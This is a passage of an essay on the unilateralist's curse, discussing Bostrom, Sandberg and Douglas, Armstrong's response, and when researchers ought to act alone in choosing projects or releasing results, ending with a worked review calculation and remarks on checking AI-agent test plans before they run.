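Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone whom most contemporaries opposed. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, most people with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. If he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted in an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing.

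They offer several replies. Successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. People may also have been too deferential in the past, so a bias towards acting alone partly corrected for that. The 2013 draft adds that the good results may have been luck, because centuries of bets on science may really have been one large correlated bet that paid off. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if people are still too deferential, adopting it could make things worse.

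*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general principle of conformity is too deferential and would slow progress further, because loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back. It cites people such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, but this is weak evidence because it picks people who turned out to be right. It also asks anyone who opposes an action to argue from the specific harm the action would do, which is more persuasive. One reader replied that Ellsberg and Galileo had different values from the people who would have stopped them, so the unilateralist's curse model, which assumes shared aims, doesn't describe their cases. It describes effective altruists better, because similar values brought them together.

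Bostrom and colleagues suggest that modern science may have little bias against acting alone, since it rewards originality. But the evidence on careers and grants mostly shows researchers and funders avoiding unusual projects. A researcher who picked her topics by imagining how a majority of her colleagues would vote would add to the caution that already holds research back.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but asks where it matters in practice. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Markets similarly rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, because society has built few safeguards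 for them. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

### Choosing a project and releasing its results

The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one person acting alone can affect everyone and the others have held back because they expect harm. Choosing a research topic usually isn't like that. Someone who spends a year on a neglected idea mostly risks wasting that year. Her colleagues may have avoided the idea because they thought it was unlikely to work or to get published, not because they thought it was dangerous.

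Releasing a result is different, because she can't take it back and one release decides the matter for everyone. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosive chain reaction. At first he kept quiet because he thought the discovery was a threat to mankind, and his calculation harmed nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues, and that set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

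A researcher can often start a long shot and decide later what to do with its results. Suppose the long shot's 5% chance of losing 30 units arises only if she publishes, and she first asks colleagues to review the result. They stop 80% of harmful results and wrongly stop 10% of good ones. The project is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.5 units, so it beats the safe project again. If the reviewers still wrongly stop 10% of good results, the long shot beats the safe project as long as they stop more than 40% of harmful ones.

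She should arrange the review before she starts, while she has no result to defend. Once she has one, her next grant may depend on publishing it, and several colleagues may already know what she found.

If running the project could do the damage, as with tests that connect capable agents to the internet, a review before publication comes too late, so someone has to check the plan before it starts. A vote among fellow testers might not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because AISI says its settings were common practice. The 3% in the table holds only if voters make independent mistakes, and five people who share a mistaken assumption will all approve. She needs at least one reviewer who doesn't share the project team's habits. At AISI, the security team noticed the problem before the people running the test did.
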